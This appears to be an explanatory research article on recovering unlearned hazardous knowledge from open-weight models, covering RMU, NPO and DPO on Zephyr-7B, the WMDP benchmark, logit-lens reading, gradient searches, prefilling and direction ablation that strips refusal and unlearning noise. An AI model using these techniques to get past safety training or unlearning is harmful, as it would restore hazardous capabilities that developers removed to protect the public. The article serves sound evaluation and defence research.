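# Recovering unlearned hazardous knowledge by controlling how an open-weight model is run

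## What unlearning promises and what an attacker with the weights controls

Machine unlearning edits a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge but keeps the rest. A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns by predicting the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. That collection usually contains material the developer would rather leave out, such as private records, copyrighted books, papers on how viruses spread, and notes on breaking into computers. Researchers have proposed unlearning for all of these. Dangerous knowledge is the most demanding case because someone may work hard to recover it.

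Someone who holds the model's weights is best placed to recover unlearned knowledge. The weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that the model computes with. Developers of open-weight models publish them for anyone to download, and no one can then recall the copies, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues point out in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models trained without the hazardous text.

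According to *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), unlearning grew out of privacy regulation and originally aimed to make the edited model indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. Retraining a model with billions of weights for every deletion would take far too much compute, so current methods adjust the finished model to try to approximate that result.

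*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applied unlearning to weapons-related knowledge. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get round the refusal. Unlearning was meant to protect against this because "even if they are jailbroken, unlearned models lack the hazardous knowledge". Li and colleagues mainly had in mind companies that keep their weights private and let customers only exchange text with the model, and they reported that further training could undo the protection in an open model. An attacker with the weights is therefore stronger than the one they designed for, but also tests their claim directly, because knowledge that has been removed should be unavailable even to someone who holds the weights.

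### Three reasons for a missing answer

Suppose a developer wants a model not to reveal which river runs through Vienna.

A model with trained refusal replies that it cannot help because safety training has made declining the likely response, but its weights still encode the Danube.

An unlearned model has had extra training meant to remove the knowledge itself. Developers supply a forget set of texts whose content the training should remove and a retain set of texts whose content it should preserve. When asked about content in the forget set, the trained model may give a wrong answer. Under RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, the method introduced with the WMDP benchmark), it tends to produce gibberish. Neither response shows whether the knowledge is gone from the weights or is still there but blocked from reaching the output.

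Capability absence means that the weights do not encode the knowledge. For example, a model whose training data never mentioned a particular river has no knowledge of that river to suppress. Data filtering, which removes hazardous text before training, aims for capability absence, and unlearning was originally defined with the same goal.

In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of methods up to mid-2026, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) place unlearning on a similar ladder. The lowest level is behavioural suppression, where the model only stops expressing the knowledge. The next is representation-level attenuation, where the internal traces weaken. The highest is true forgetting, where the model is equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. They hold that hazardous knowledge calls for true forgetting, and that none of the method families they reviewed achieves it.

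### How a transformer produces an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and looks up each token in a table. The table supplies an embedding, a list of several thousand numbers that stands for the token inside the model. The embedding is the starting value of a running vector, one per token, that researchers call the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it:

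$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the vector as it enters layer $\ell$. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP part (a small neural network) transforms each token's vector separately. Each layer can only add to the vector, though what it adds may cancel or outweigh what was there before. Much of the trouble with unlearning comes from this additive structure.

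After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final token into a score $z_v$ for each token $v$ in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

For the text "The river that runs through Vienna is the", a capable model puts most of the probability on "Danube". Since all the layers write to the same vector, a researcher can also apply this last step early to see what the model would output if it stopped partway. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) could read correct answers to biology questions off the residual stream at layer 19 of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with seven billion weights and 32 layers. A model can thus carry an answer for many layers before it shows in the text, so a method could block the answer from reaching the output without removing anything from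 the model.

### What the holder of the weights can change

A customer of a closed model chooses the input text and sees the output text, sometimes with a few probabilities. Someone running a downloaded model on their own machine can stop the computation at any step, read the intermediate values and change them.

An attacker who has the weights can manipulate the model in several ways without training it. The attacker can alter activations, the vectors passing through the layers, for instance by subtracting the part of the residual stream that lies along a chosen direction. The attacker can also skip the embedding table and feed in vectors that correspond to no token, or search for a string of real tokens to put in front of the question. These last two methods rely on gradients, which measure how a small change in each input number would raise or lower the probability of a chosen output.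 Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, whereas these methods keep the weights fixed and adjust the input. An attack that uses full access to the model but leaves its weights unchanged is called a white-box inference-time attack.

Shankar and colleagues observe that most published tests of unlearning assume a much weaker attacker, a black-box one who can only send prompts. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) explains that a set of prompts that fails to elicit a capability gives only a lower bound on the worst the model can do, and has little bearing on an open model that people can modify. The paper therefore tests capability-removal methods against six attacks on activations or weights and five on inputs. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) take the same approach at a larger scale, with 21 open-weight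 models and nine kinds of tampering.

A real attacker can also change the weights. Brief fine-tuning, meaning a little more training on chosen examples, often restores removed knowledge too; researchers call this a relearning attack. Fixed-weight attacks are worth treating separately because they give clearer evidence that the knowledge was still in the model. If someone fine-tunes a model on virology papers and it then answers virology questions, the papers may have taught it the answers. That explanation mostly doesn't apply when the weights are fixed, and Łucki and colleagues argue that fixed-weight attacks can reach only knowledge that survived in the weights. (They exclude only fine-tuning from this argument, but their pruning attack should be excluded too, because it deletes weights.) The argument is good but not conclusive, because an attacker who optimizes an input against known correct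 answers might introduce some of those answers through the input.

### Measuring hazardous knowledge without publishing it

Testing any of this requires questions that a dangerous model could answer, but a public list of dangerous questions and answers would itself be a hazard. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark built by Li and colleagues, avoids this problem by asking about closely related knowledge instead. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, including 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, the version in a UK government library of model tests, gives the same total.

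Academics and technical consultants wrote questions about precursors, neighbours or components of the knowledge they wanted to keep from attackers, in the sense that understanding how a lock's pins work is a component of knowing how to pick it. The team dropped questions that domain experts flagged as seeming sensitive. Two further experts then checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the set against US export-control rules. In the benchmark's first release, Li and colleagues kept 122 of the dropped biology questions as a private set and found that models scored about the same on them as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge.

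The test measures knowledge, so a high score does not show that a model could help anyone build a weapon. Li and colleagues say that such a model may be unable to combine the facts into the long sequence of steps required. They are more confident that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. That seems right for an ordinary model, but for an unlearned one it assumes that the knowledge is absent, which is the point in dispute, since suppressed knowledge also produces low scores.

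A method could also get a low WMDP score by damaging the model's general abilities. Researchers check for this with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the exam, which covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Like WMDP, it has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%, and its test portion contains 14,079 questions. In the first WMDP experiments, one older unlearning method lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score by only about ten points but its MMLU score by 17. Attacks need the same check, because an intervention could restore the model's knowledge of virology while ruining everything else.

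WMDP, MMLU and Zephyr-7B remain a standard combination. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which proposes a new unlearning method, uses all three, along with the smaller Phi-1.5B. Reusing them makes results easy to compare, but it also means that much of the evidence comes from small models that are several years old.

### The main comparison

Łucki and colleagues ran the fullest side-by-side test of these attacks on unlearning and on refusal training, and published the peer-reviewed version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They suspected that unlearning hides knowledge in much the same way as safety training does, and would be vulnerable to similar attacks.

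They compared versions of a single model, Zephyr-7B. For RMU they used the checkpoint (a saved set of weights) released by the method's developers, and they trained the other versions themselves. NPO, or Negative Preference Optimization, unlearns by lowering the probability of answers from the forget set. They added a term that protects the retain set, because without it the model collapsed. DPO, or Direct Preference Optimization, is a safety-training method and was the refusal baseline. To train the NPO and DPO versions, they had a GPT-4-series model write multiple-choice questions from the WMDP documents. For hazardous topics, the DPO data marked a refusal as preferred and the correct option as rejected. They trained the DPO model to refuse only on these topics, not on harmful requests in general, which keeps the comparison with unlearning fair.

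To score a model they ignored what it would write and took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D had the highest probability. The aim was to catch knowledge lying behind a refusal. Before any attack, the accuracies in per cent were these:

| Version of Zephyr-7B | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4 | 42.6 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 29.9 | 27.7 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 32.7 | 52.1 |
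| DPO (refusal) | 27.9 | 33.5 | 49.7 |

NPO and DPO each have separate biology and cybersecurity versions, and their MMLU figures are for the biology versions. RMU barely reduces the model's general ability, while NPO and DPO lower its MMLU score by six to eight points.

The model trained with DPO to refuse has the lowest biology score. Nobody claims that DPO deletes knowledge, but comparing the probabilities of the answer letters still did not reveal the model's knowledge, presumably because training had lowered the probability of the correct option itself. So a score near chance, even under this more thorough scoring rule, is no evidence that unlearning did anything deeper than refusal training.

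Łucki and colleagues instead judge unlearning by whether it withstands attack. They count it as a safety failure if at least one method recovers significant accuracy, either without changing the weights or by training on data that has little or nothing to do with the removed knowledge. They therefore excluded ECO, which scores very well on WMDP but works by detecting suspicious prompts and corrupting them before they reach an unchanged model. They regard it as a filter that leaves the knowledge intact.

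As is usual in security, one successful attack is enough to show that unlearning failed, but no number of failed attacks can rule out a better one. The set-up also gives the attacker access to the original model from before unlearning, or a close equivalent. A real attacker who had the original would simply use it, so the set-up makes more sense as a way to examine what the weights contain than as a simulation of a likely attack. Some of the attacks also work without the original, though usually less well.

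### How much came back

"Significant accuracy" has no number attached, and raw scores are awkward to compare when models start from different places. The recovery fraction puts them on one scale. It divides the accuracy that an attack regains by the accuracy that unlearning took away:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{attacked}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

A value of 0 means that the attack achieved nothing, and 1 that it brought the model back to its original score. RMU cut Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy from 64.4% to 29.9%, a loss of 34.5 points. An attack that lifts the unlearned model to 53.9% has regained 24.0 of them, so

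$$R = \frac{53.9 - 29.9}{64.4 - 29.9} = \frac{24.0}{34.5} \approx 0.70$$

or 70%.

These numbers are somewhat noisy because the 1,273 questions are a sample of those that could have been written. For a model with true accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or about 1.3 points for WMDP-Bio across most of the relevant range. A gap of 0.3 points between two models is a difference of four questions, which is too small to distinguish from sampling noise. In the worked case, the error on the recovery fraction is around five percentage points if the three scores are treated as independent. This is probably an overestimate, since all three scores come from the same questions.

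The RMU model's 29.9%, however, is about four standard errors above the 25% expected from guessing, so it is not noise. Some knowledge may still be reaching the model's answers, or the wording of the options may reveal some correct answers, in which case a model with no relevant knowledge might also score somewhat above 25%. O'Brien and colleagues considered this weakness in the questions serious enough to build a subset of WMDP-Bio to limit it.

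Cybersecurity results need more caution. Zephyr-7B scored only 42.6% on cybersecurity before unlearning, and RMU lowered that to 27.7%, a loss of 14.9 points. The standard error per score is slightly smaller, at about 1.1 points, but the recovery fraction divides that error by a much smaller gap, so an estimate of 50% could easily be off by nine percentage points in either direction. Łucki and colleagues put their biology results first for this reason.

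## How RMU and related methods suppress knowledge

RMU suppresses hazardous knowledge in Zephyr-7B by changing only three of the model's 32 layers. It trains the model to scramble its residual stream partway through, whereas most training methods compare the model's output with a desired output. Li and colleagues reasoned that activations carry knowledge, so scrambling them on hazardous text should leave the later layers with little they can use.

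### The RMU objective

RMU begins with two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference, and training changes the other so as to minimize the sum of a forget loss and a retain loss. The forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is a text from the forget set $D_{\text{forget}}$, $L_x$ is its number of tokens, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such texts. The residual-stream vector for token $t$ after one chosen early layer is $h_\theta(t)$, taken from the copy being trained, which has weights $\theta$. The target vector is $c\,\mathbf{u}$, where $c$ sets its length and $\mathbf{u}$ is a unit vector in a random direction that Li and colleagues draw once and keep throughout training. The loss is the average squared distance between the activations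 on hazardous text and this arbitrary target.

The retain loss keeps the model's other activations where they were:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{\text{orig}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $h_{\text{orig}}(t)$ is the vector that the frozen copy produces for the same token. The full objective is $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, and a larger $\alpha$ protects general ability more strongly.

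Suppose a toy model's residual stream holds two numbers per token and the forget set is about rivers. Before training, "Danube" produces the vector (1, 2) and "Rhine" produces (2, −1). With $\mathbf{u}$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ = 10, the target is (6, 8), and training moves both vectors towards it. If training succeeded completely, the later layers would receive the same long vector for both rivers and could no longer distinguish them. Texts about mountains belong to the retain set, so their vectors barely move.

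Li and colleagues computed both losses at a single layer and updated only that layer and the two before it. In Zephyr-7B these are layers 5, 6 and 7, counting from zero. The other 29 layers keep the weights they had before unlearning.

Their experiments suggested that lengthening the activations in early layers makes them hard for later layers to process. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) examined this further by keeping $c$ fixed and moving the edit from layer to layer. RMU worked in layers 3 to 10 of Zephyr-7B and did little from layer 11 onwards. In those later layers, the activations on hazardous text were already longer than the target, and training failed to shift them. A larger $c$ lowered WMDP accuracy faster but also reduced MMLU accuracy more. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, sets the target's length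 in proportion to the original activation's length. At layer 7, it lowered the model's accuracy to 23.7% on biology and 26.5% on cybersecurity, about what guessing would give, and left MMLU at 55.0%.

RMU's results also depend on the choice of texts. For the forget set, Li and colleagues used biology papers and documents from public code repositories. They also compiled retain sets on neighbouring subjects, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia text, because training on texts close to the forget set risked restoring the removed knowledge. Using Wikipedia made the removal less precise, and MMLU accuracy fell steeply in virology and computer security, though it held up in college biology and college computer science. The method also worked reasonably well on Yi-34B, a model about five times larger, where biology accuracy dropped from 75.3% to 30.7% and MMLU accuracy by only two points.

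### How the noise spreads through a text

The forget loss applies equally to every token of a hazardous text, but nothing identifies a text as hazardous until a telling word appears. Łucki and colleagues found where this happened in one biology question by comparing the tokens' vectors at layer 7, the last edited layer. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The vectors showed no sign of the noise up to the 22nd position. The next token was "vir", the beginning of "virulence", and from there nearly all the vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with similarities above 0.8. The main exceptions were formatting tokens at the end of the prompt.

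Tokens in these models cannot attend to later tokens, so a noisy token can affect every token after it but none before it. Łucki and colleagues liken the result to a step function that switches on at the trigger and stays on.

RMU's trigger is imprecise, so harmless questions can set it off. When researchers asked the RMU model how to protect oneself from bacteria, it began with sound advice about washing hands for at least 20 seconds. A few words later it wrote "sananitizer", and the answer soon became a string of meaningless fragments. Questions about viruses or pathogens had the same effect. The researchers suspect a feedback loop, in which a mildly suspicious question leads to an answer containing more suspicious words, each of which adds more noise.

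The noise also affects the model's scores for the next token. Dang and colleagues found that the highest score in the vocabulary at each step of an answer was generally lower after RMU. This fits their theoretical account, in which random activations at an early layer lead to random scores at the end. To measure the effect on good answers, Łucki and colleagues had the original Zephyr-7B continue the WMDP biology questions and computed the perplexity of those continuations, a measure of how improbable a text is under a given model. Perplexity was about 1,600 times higher for the RMU model than for the original.

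### What DPO and NPO change

DPO and NPO change the probability of whole answers. Training can adjust any of the model's weights to do this, and neither method directly constrains the activations.

DPO learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

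In this formula, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for a frozen reference copy. The preferred answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. The function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the reference.

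In the refusal data of Łucki and colleagues, $y_w$ was one of 80 stock refusals and $y_l$ was the correct option. For the question about Vienna's river, such training would raise the probability of "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" and lower the probability of "B. Danube". The loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios, so it can fall because the refusal becomes more likely, the correct answer becomes less likely, or both.

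Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, derived NPO by deleting the preferred answer from the DPO formula. What remains is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $y$ is the original answer to a prompt in the forget set. The loss falls as the model makes that answer less likely than the reference copy does. Nothing specifies what the model should answer instead.

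Gradient ascent, an older and blunter method, pursues the same goal by reversing training on the forget set. It minimizes $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which has no lower limit, so the updates don't weaken even after the answer has become very improbable. The model's general ability soon drops to zero and its output turns to gibberish, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse.

NPO avoids much of this by weighting each update. If $r$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, differentiating the loss shows that NPO's gradient equals the gradient-ascent one multiplied by

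$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

At the start of training, $r = 1$ and $w = 1$, so NPO and gradient ascent take the same step. With $\beta = 1$, once the probability of "Danube" has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, $w$ is about 0.02 and the example barely affects the model's weights. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $w$ approaches 1 everywhere and NPO becomes gradient ascent. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes NPO as a stabilized form of gradient ascent.

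Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on invented biographies of 200 authors. NPO variants were the first to give reasonable results when the model had to forget at least half of them, whereas earlier methods had trouble forgetting a tenth. Removing knowledge of whole scientific fields is harder. To keep Zephyr-7B from collapsing, Łucki and colleagues added a retain loss, $-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$ over the retain set, which rewards the model for keeping the answers in that set likely.

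A drawback of the weighting is that training eases off once the answer is improbable at the output, even if the weights still encode the fact behind it. The same is true of DPO. Łucki and colleagues conclude more generally that training a model only on its outputs may hide knowledge instead of erasing it. RMU does train on the model's internal activations, but its loss measures only those activations, not what the other 29 layers could still do with clean ones.

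### Why RMU first looked robust

A model with a low score may still contain the knowledge, so Li and colleagues checked for it with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer from the activations at one layer. They trained the probes on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They concluded that RMU does more than superficially mask the information.

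Li and colleagues also ran GCG, the standard gradient-guided search for adversarial token strings, against Yi-34B. They slightly reworded one biology question and one cybersecurity question so that the original model refused to answer. The search broke that refusal in fewer than 50 steps. Against the RMU version, it ran for 2,500 steps, more than seven hours on one processor, and the model still produced gibberish. The experiment used only two prompts, and they called it qualitative. They also noted that RMU, having edited only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

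Dang and colleagues offered an explanation for the failed search. GCG chooses its token substitutions by asking how the attacker's loss $\mathcal{J}$ would respond to a small change at each position of the input. Suppose that RMU has worked perfectly, so that every token of a hazardous prompt has nearly the same vector at the edited layer:

$$h(x_i) = c\,\mathbf{u} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

with $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ a small error. Write $g$ for everything the later layers do. The attacker's loss is then $\mathcal{J}(g(c\,\mathbf{u} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}))$. Since $c$ and $\mathbf{u}$ were settled before training began, this hardly depends on which tokens the prompt contains, and its gradient with respect to each token is close to zero. Whatever signal is left comes from $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ and tells the attacker almost nothing about which substitution would help.

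The argument follows from its assumption, but the assumption is stronger than the measurements support. In the "virulence" prompt, the tokens before the trigger carried no noise, and those after it were similar but not identical. Dang and colleagues relied on the GCG test by Li and colleagues for evidence that the search fails in this way. They also modelled an attacker who adds a string after the question. Because tokens cannot attend to later ones, such a string cannot remove noise that the question has already triggered. Searches adapted to RMU put the string before the question instead.

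A flat gradient describes the loss only around the current prompt. It is not evidence that every other input or intervention would also fail to make $g$ answer correctly. Dang and colleagues present RMU as a defender that makes the attacker miscalculate, which fairly describes an obstacle to one kind of search. Łucki and colleagues warn that noise-based unlearning can therefore look more effective than it is when researchers test it with standard GCG.

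Łucki and colleagues found a related reason for the failure by testing a prefilling attack, in which someone supplies the opening of the answer and lets the model continue. The attack is meant for models trained to refuse, which may continue as if they had already agreed to help. The researchers gave the RMU model the question and part of a correct answer, trying openings of several lengths, and it produced gibberish every time. The question had already triggered the noise, and a correct opening does not remove it.

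Standard GCG looks for a string that makes the model start its answer in a chosen way, usually with words of agreement. This achieves little if the model can't continue correctly even from a correct opening. Łucki and colleagues also had no significant success with ordinary prompts that paraphrased questions to avoid keywords, translated them into less common languages or added examples of compliance. RMU would therefore have seemed fairly effective to a customer limited to such prompts.

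### Reading answers from the layers

Researchers call the technique of reading answers off an earlier layer the logit lens. It applies the model's output matrix $W$, which normally sees only the last layer's vector, to the vector from layer $\ell$:

$$z^{(\ell)} = W h^{(\ell)}$$

This description omits a rescaling step. Unlike a linear probe, the method needs no training because it uses the model's own output matrix. Łucki and colleagues applied it after every layer and compared the four answer letters as usual. If a model computed the right answer and suppressed it only in the late layers, the correct letter should stand out at some earlier layer.

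These are the biology accuracies at each model's best layer. The recovery fractions compare them with the models' normal scores:

| Version of Zephyr-7B | Best layer, WMDP-Bio (%) | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.2 | – |
| RMU | 31.8 | 6% |
| NPO | 38.6 | 26% |
| DPO (refusal) | 48.2 | 56% |

After DPO, much of the knowledge is still readable in the model's middle layers. Łucki and colleagues report 56% accuracy for DPO in their text and 48.2% in their table, but the order of the methods is the same either way. RMU's gain of 1.9 points is hardly distinguishable from noise, especially since it comes from the best of 32 layers, and it disappeared when they repeated the test with questions in chat format. On cybersecurity, the best layer reached 39.2% for DPO, compared with 42.7% for the original model and about 30% for both unlearning methods.

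The residual stream holds only what the model has computed on the current run, so RMU can look like the most thorough of the three methods in these results without having erased the knowledge from the weights. Łucki and colleagues credit unlearning with removing knowledge from the residual stream more effectively than refusal training does. In the original Zephyr-7B, the right answers become readable at layer 19. In the RMU version, the noise is already in place at layer 7, so the layers in between receive noise instead of the question. Those layers still have their original weights, but without the question they can't compute an answer that the lens or a probe could detect.

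Unreadable activations and useless gradients therefore do not show that the knowledge is gone from the weights. A fairer test must restore usable input to the later layers. When Łucki and colleagues subtracted the noise from RMU's activations, they recovered most or all of the lost accuracy, depending on how they estimated the noise.

NPO injects no fixed noise vector, so its 38.6% result could mean either that training weakened the knowledge itself or that it blocked the answer at an earlier stage than DPO did. The logit lens cannot distinguish between the two.

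### A detector in front of an unchanged model

ECO (embedding-corrupted prompts), the filter that Łucki and colleagues left out of their comparison, leaves the language model's weights unchanged. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) introduced the method. A separate classifier reads each prompt and estimates whether it concerns the material to be forgotten. If the estimate passes a threshold, ECO adds noise to the prompt's embeddings before the language model processes them. Other prompts go through untouched. Because ECO never trains the language model, it works on models of almost any size, and the paper reports minimal side effects in tests on models from 0.5 to 236 billion parameters.

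Whether ECO counts as unlearning depends on the definition. The ECO paper considers a user who sees only outputs, and requires those outputs to be statistically similar to those of a model retrained without the forget set. ECO can meet that standard without deleting anything from the model. Łucki and colleagues reject the standard for language models because an attacker may retrieve knowledge from the weights even when the outputs show no trace of it. They add that ECO moves the security problem to its classifier, a small language model that an attacker might fool, but they did not test this.

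The output-based definition is defensible for a company that keeps its weights private, and ECO could be a useful filter there. The dispute hardly matters in practice for an open-weight model, because anyone running it can leave out the classifier.

Although RMU and ECO are defined differently, both respond to telltale words by adding noise, and RMU leaves most of the model unchanged. But RMU's detector is part of the edited weights, so an attacker cannot simply leave it out and has to cancel its effect while the model runs.

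## Removing directions from the model's activations

Direction ablation, which some papers call orthogonalization, removes an activation vector's component along one chosen direction by subtracting it. If an attacker knows the direction of RMU's noise, this subtraction alone can cancel the noise while the model runs.

### Subtracting a direction

To find a direction, researchers usually average the activations over two sets of text, or over the same text in two models, and take the difference. Dividing by its length gives a unit vector:

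$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{\boldsymbol{\mu}_1 - \boldsymbol{\mu}_2}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}_1 - \boldsymbol{\mu}_2\rVert}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}_1$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_2$ are the two means. The dot product $\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{h}$ measures how far an activation $\mathbf{h}$ extends along $\mathbf{r}$, and ablation removes exactly that much:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{r}$$

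Suppose the two means in a toy model are (4, 5) and (1, 1). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\mathbf{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8). For a token with $\mathbf{h}$ = (2, 6), the dot product is 1.2 + 4.8 = 6, and

$$\mathbf{h}' = (2, 6) - 6\,(0.6, 0.8) = (-1.6, 1.2)$$

The new vector has no component along $\mathbf{r}$, because 0.6 × (−1.6) + 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.

Averaging helps because any two texts differ in many ways, and most of those differences cancel out over many texts, while the differences between the two groups remain in their means. The calculation needs no gradients or correct answers.

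Ablation sets the component along $\mathbf{r}$ to zero, whatever its value was in the original model, so it also removes anything useful that the original model stored along $\mathbf{r}$. In the toy case, this removes half of the vector. A real residual stream has several thousand dimensions and loses only one, but the loss can still matter, so researchers check the model's MMLU score afterwards.

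Ablation usually removes the direction at every layer, since a later layer can add it back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of how language models switch between kinds of response, did this at all 80 layers of a model and compared the result with removing a random direction. Ablating the fitted direction reduced the number of replies showing one response pattern from 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 when the researchers swapped the data for fitting and testing. Removing a random direction changed the wording of more than 80% of the replies but preserved the pattern. Without such a control, an attack might seem to depend on the chosen direction when any disturbance would have had the same effect.

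### From refusal to unlearning

Unlearning researchers took this technique from research on refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. For each model, they computed a direction by taking the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction from the activations sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

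The attack had little other effect on the models. In the largest model of each of five families, MMLU accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +0.1 points. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The attack's success depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. On another set of harmful requests, it succeeded 22.6% of the time against Llama-2 7B with the default system prompt and 79.9% without it. The second figure matters more for an open-weight model, since whoever runs the model can leave out the system prompt.

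Arditi and colleagues also showed that an attacker can get the same outputs by editing the weights so that no layer can write along $\mathbf{r}$. The attacker could then share the edited copy, and its users would not have to intervene on the activations. This makes it harder to separate attacks that leave the weights unchanged from attacks that change them. But the edit involves no further training, so it is as good as ablation for showing what the original weights already held.

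The phrase "single direction" can mislead, because removing one direction may disable a behaviour that involves several. Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and left open whether the direction represents refusal or something like danger. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, and some components of refusal remained after ablation. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes other work that found families of directions that can control refusal, and a separate direction for recognizing harm.

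If unlearning only taught a model to refuse, ablating its refusal direction should bring the answers back. An informal project in 2026 tested this on six unlearned versions of the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Only one version, a variant of RMU called ILU-RMU, yielded a clean refusal direction. Ablating it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero, but WMDP-Bio accuracy did not rise, and the 95% confidence interval excluded any gain above 1.4 points. Of the others, the ordinary RMU version kept refusing some requests after ablation, one version rarely refused harmful requests even before ablation, and three produced text too degraded to judge.

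The multiple-choice format weakens the ILU-RMU result, which seems to separate unlearning from refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) tested two ordinary chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on WMDP questions. The models refused some open-ended questions but almost never refused the same questions when given four options and told to reply with a letter. For questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused, that instruction lowered the probability of an opening typical of refusals from about 0.5 to 0.05. Ablating the refusal direction made refusal less likely on open-ended questions but hardly changed the probability of the correct letter.

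The refusal direction thus has little influence on WMDP scores even in a model that has not undergone unlearning. The null result for ILU-RMU is good evidence that refusal did not cause its low score, but we can infer little from it about whether refusal would hide answers to open-ended questions.

### A single direction against RMU

For RMU, the noise is the more promising direction to remove. Two researchers tried this in 2024, in a few days of informal work on Zephyr-7B. They ran the original model and the RMU version on the same hazardous prompts and compared the activations at the end of each prompt. The activations diverged sharply just after the last edited layer, where those of the RMU version also had a much larger norm.

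The researchers estimated the noise direction from the mean difference between the models' activations, once for biology and once for cybersecurity, and removed both directions throughout the model. The model then wrote mostly coherent text again and regained about 71% of the lost accuracy on WMDP-Bio and 45% on WMDP-Cyber.

They concluded that RMU works at two levels. The shallow mechanism is the noise, which ablation removes. The deeper one accounts for the 29% of the biology gap and 55% of the cybersecurity gap that remain after ablation. The model's text also suggested a deeper effect. When the ablated model was asked for a specific fact that the original model had supplied, it replied fluently that no such fact was known.

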